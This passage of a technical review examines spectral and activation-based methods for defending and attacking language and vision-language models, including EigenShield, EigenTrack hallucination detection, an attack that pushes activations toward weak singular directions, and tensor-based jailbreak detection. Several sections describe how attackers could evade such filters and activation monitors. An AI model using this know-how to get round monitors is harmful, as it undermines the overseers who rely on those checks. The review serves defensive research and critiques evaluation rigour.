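On LLaVA-1.5 with RealToxicityPrompts, EigenShield lowered the attack success rate more than adversarial training, which reduced it to 28.2%, and the best competing defence, which reduced it to 24.7%. EigenShield did this without retraining the model.

Another result in the same paper makes these reductions harder to interpret. When Darabi and colleagues paired RealToxicityPrompts texts with ordinary photographs, undefended LLaVA-1.5 produced harmful text only 1.1% of the time. Replacing every image with an unrelated photograph would therefore probably have reduced harmful output more than EigenShield did, but it would have made the model useless for questions about pictures. The published tables measure harmful output but not whether the model can still describe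 an image correctly, so they don't show how much useful information EigenShield removes.

Darabi and colleagues used five kinds of attack in a further comparison, but none of their attacks accounted for the filter. An attacker who knew about the filter could try to confine the perturbation to components with large eigenvalues, much as Carlini and Wagner confined theirs to the leading principal components.

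### EigenTrack: following the spectrum as a model writes

EigenTrack monitors a language model while it generates text. At each step, it takes the activations of the most recent $N$ tokens from several layers and arranges them in a matrix with one row per token. The singular values of this matrix give the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the covariance, from which the method computes 22 statistics. These include the largest eigenvalues, the gaps between them, the distance from the Marchenko–Pastur distribution, and the spectral entropy

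$$S = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}.$$

Entropy is high when many directions have similar shares of the variance. A small recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, then classifies the sequence of statistics.

The paper's hypothesis is that hallucinated text has less structure, so its spectrum moves towards that of noise. In the examples it plots, hallucinated text has higher entropy and lies closer to the Marchenko–Pastur distribution, but the sum of its leading eigenvalues is also larger. The paper interprets the larger sum as variance concentrating in a few directions, which seems to contradict the higher entropy. The sum and the entropy can both increase if the total variance rises. For example, if eigenvalues of 6, 1 and 1 become 8, 6 and 6, the leading eigenvalue grows, but the entropy also rises from 0.74 to 1.09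 because the variance is spread more evenly. *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning*, a thesis that presents the same detector, associates these failures with *added* correlated directions, so the explanation of the signal is still unsettled.

On seven models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, EigenTrack's AUC was between 0.82 and 0.94 for detecting hallucinations and between 0.86 and 0.96 for detecting unfamiliar inputs. On the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, it scored 0.894 for hallucinations, compared with 0.871 for the best competing method. For unfamiliar inputs on the same model, it scored 0.924, barely above the 0.921 of an existing method that needs no labelled examples of unfamiliar inputs.

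The way the paper built its test sets also affects what these scores mean. It gave the model a passage with an unrelated question and treated the answer as hallucinated. For factual answers, it used a question that belonged to the passage. A detector could separate these cases by recognising a mismatch between passage and question, whether or not the answer was false. The unfamiliar inputs were legal questions and the familiar ones were general questions, so a detector could have separated them by vocabulary or subject alone.

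None of the tests used adversarial inputs. An attacker can search for inputs whose spectral statistics look normal, whereas legal questions and ordinary hallucinations are not chosen to evade a detector.

### Where untargeted attacks move the activations

In July 2026, Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues measured how attacks move a model's activations relative to the singular vectors of its weights. The attacks were untargeted, meaning any wrong description of the picture counted as a success. The team tested three vision-language models: Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters), Qwen2.5-VL (7 billion) and LLaVA-1.5 (7 billion).

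Let $h_1, \dots, h_N$ be the activations of the tokens entering a layer, and let the columns of $B$ be the $k$ right singular vectors of the layer's weight matrix with the smallest singular values. The measure is the average share of each token's energy along these weak directions:

$$\Psi_k = \frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{\lVert B^\top h_1\rVert_2^2}{\lVert h_1\rVert_2^2} + \dots + \frac{\lVert B^\top h_N\rVert_2^2}{\lVert h_N\rVert_2^2}\right).$$

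The average share of activation energy in the weak directions ranges from 0 to 1. For the earlier matrix with singular values 3 and 1, the weak direction is $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$. A token with activations (2, 2) has none of its energy there, and a token with activations (3, 1) has 20%, so the average is 0.1. If activations pointed in random directions, the average would be $k/n$, where $k$ is the number of weak directions and $n$ is the number of inputs. For ten weak directions in a layer with 4,096 inputs, that is about 0.24%.

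The main measurement used 100 images and a budget of 0.005, a little over one brightness level. The attack makes the activations in every block as different as possible from the clean ones, and its objective does not involve singular vectors. Even so, the share along the ten weakest directions rose at the gate and up projections, the layers that begin the model's feed-forward blocks, while the share along the ten strongest stayed the same or fell. Attention layers did not show this pattern. In two sample images on Gemma 3, the drift towards the weakest directions grew as the attack progressed.

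This is consistent with attacks following the Jacobian's top singular vectors, which are the pixel directions that change a layer's activations most. An attack could change those activations strongly and still move them towards the weak directions here, along which the *next* layer responds least. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues suggest that information about the picture is lost in this way.

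They tested the idea by adding $\Psi_k$ to the attack's objective, so that the attack pushed activations towards the weak directions. They measured how much of the model's original description survived the attack, on a scale from 0 to 1, using the longest sequence of words that the original and new descriptions shared in order. On Qwen2.5-VL with a budget of 0.004, optimising $\Psi_k$ alone gave an average score of 0.03, compared with 0.23 for the strongest existing attack. Pushing the activations towards the strongest directions instead did much less damage. These results are good evidence that moving activations towards the weak directions can disrupt Qwen2.5-VL.

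The advantage was smaller on the other models. With a budget of 0.005, the new attack lowered the score on LLaVA-1.5 to 0.24, compared with 0.29 for the strongest existing attack. On Gemma 3 the scores were 0.22 for the new attack and 0.23 for the existing one, and with a budget of 0.004 the existing attack was slightly better.

The team attributes this difference to the number of weak directions in each model, but their counts only partly support this. Outside the attention layers, the smallest singular value was below 0.001 in 25% of Qwen2.5-VL's weight matrices, 28% of LLaVA-1.5's and 12% of Gemma 3's. Gemma 3's low count fits its small effect. But the new attack's advantage was much smaller on LLaVA-1.5 than on Qwen2.5-VL, even though LLaVA-1.5 had a slightly higher share of such matrices. The counts also show only whether a matrix has at least one weak direction, not how many.

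Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues measured the drift to explain attacks and did not build a detector, though the drift might seem useful for detection and resembles the signal that Rezaei used in image classifiers. They plotted the layer-by-layer changes without giving averages, AUCs or false positive rates. They also did not compare the attacks with random noise of the same size. Training may have fitted the weights so that clean activations have unusually little energy along the weak directions, and any disturbance could then increase it. Their attack can raise $\Psi_k$ by following its gradient, so an attacker facing a detector might be able to lower it in the same way.

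### Jailbreak prompts and tensor decomposition

A text jailbreak may ask the model to play a character or ignore its earlier instructions, and it usually isn't a slightly altered version of a harmless prompt. A detector therefore usually has no clean version to subtract, so it has to compare jailbreaks with other people's harmless prompts.

Kadali and Papalexakis (2025), in *Do Internal Layers of LLMs Reveal Patterns for Jailbreak Detection?*, did this with a tensor, a three-dimensional array of numbers. One prompt gives a matrix of activations, with a row for each token position and a column for each dimension. Stacking these matrices for $K$ prompts gives a tensor $X$. They approximated it as

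$$X_{mnk} \approx \sum_{r=1}^{R} a_{mr}\, b_{nr}\, c_{kr}.$$

Each of the $R$ terms is a pattern over token positions ($a$) and activation dimensions ($b$), and $c_{kr}$ is the strength of pattern $r$ in prompt $k$. Like the SVD, the decomposition writes an array as a sum of simple patterns, but its patterns need not be perpendicular and it does not produce a singular-value spectrum. A standard classifier then uses the $R$ strengths to label each prompt.

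The team used 240 prompts on GPT-J, a transformer with 6 billion parameters, and 400 on Mamba-2, a language model that replaces attention with a running internal state. They tested four classifiers with five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the prompts serves once as the test set. The best F1 scores were 94.5% on GPT-J, using the attention output of layer 26, and 94.2% on Mamba-2, using the equivalent component in layer 32. Performance varied widely between layers. On Mamba-2, the same component scored at most 79% in the early layers tested and at most 81.5% in the late ones.

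All the Mamba-2 scores match multiples of 0.25%, as they would if they were shares of 400 prompts, so they are probably plain accuracies (micro-averaged F1 equals accuracy). Some information about the test prompts also leaked indirectly to the classifier, because the team computed the patterns from all the prompts before splitting them for cross-validation. This may have had little effect, since the decomposition did not use the labels, but a deployed detector would have to apply patterns it had already learned to new prompts.

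Topic and wording are a larger problem. Jailbreak prompts often contain role-play, hypothetical scenarios and commands to ignore instructions, while ordinary prompts seldom do. A language model's activations reflect these differences, so a classifier could separate the two groups without detecting anything specific to a successful jailbreak. Prompt length could have a similar effect. The tensor needs the same number of token positions for every prompt, so short prompts need padding or long ones cutting, and padding could reveal which prompts were short.

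The choice of GPT-J makes this explanation more likely. GPT-J is a base model that was trained to continue text and was not trained to refuse harmful requests, so a jailbreak prompt has no safety training to overcome. Any difference in its activations must come from the prompts. To isolate an effect of jailbreaking, researchers would need a model that does refuse and closely matched prompts. They could compare a harmful request with and without the jailbreak wording, and also test that wording around a harmless request. Comparison with a classifier trained only on the prompts' words would show how much the activations add. The 2025 study included none of these controls.

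Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, extended the analysis to eight models, including base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 and Mistral, and an "abliterated" Llama, which is an instruction-tuned model with its safety behaviour disabled. They found similar separation between jailbreak and harmless prompts across the models. This shows that the separation does not depend on a particular architecture or on safety training, but one would also expect it if the models were encoding differences in content and style.

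In the 2026 study, Kadali and Papalexakis also used the patterns to change how the abliterated Llama responds. Their method scores each layer by how strongly its activations resemble those of known jailbreaks, then skips the high-scoring layers. This blocked 78% of jailbreak attempts and preserved normal behaviour on 94% of harmless prompts. If 10 prompts in 1,000 were jailbreaks, the method would block about 8 of them and disrupt about 59 harmless ones. They caution that a layer where jailbreaks and harmless prompts separate clearly does not necessarily cause the jailbreak.

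Attackers can also design prompts that evade monitors of a language model's activations, so a monitor's high score on a fixed set of prompts is weak evidence of security.
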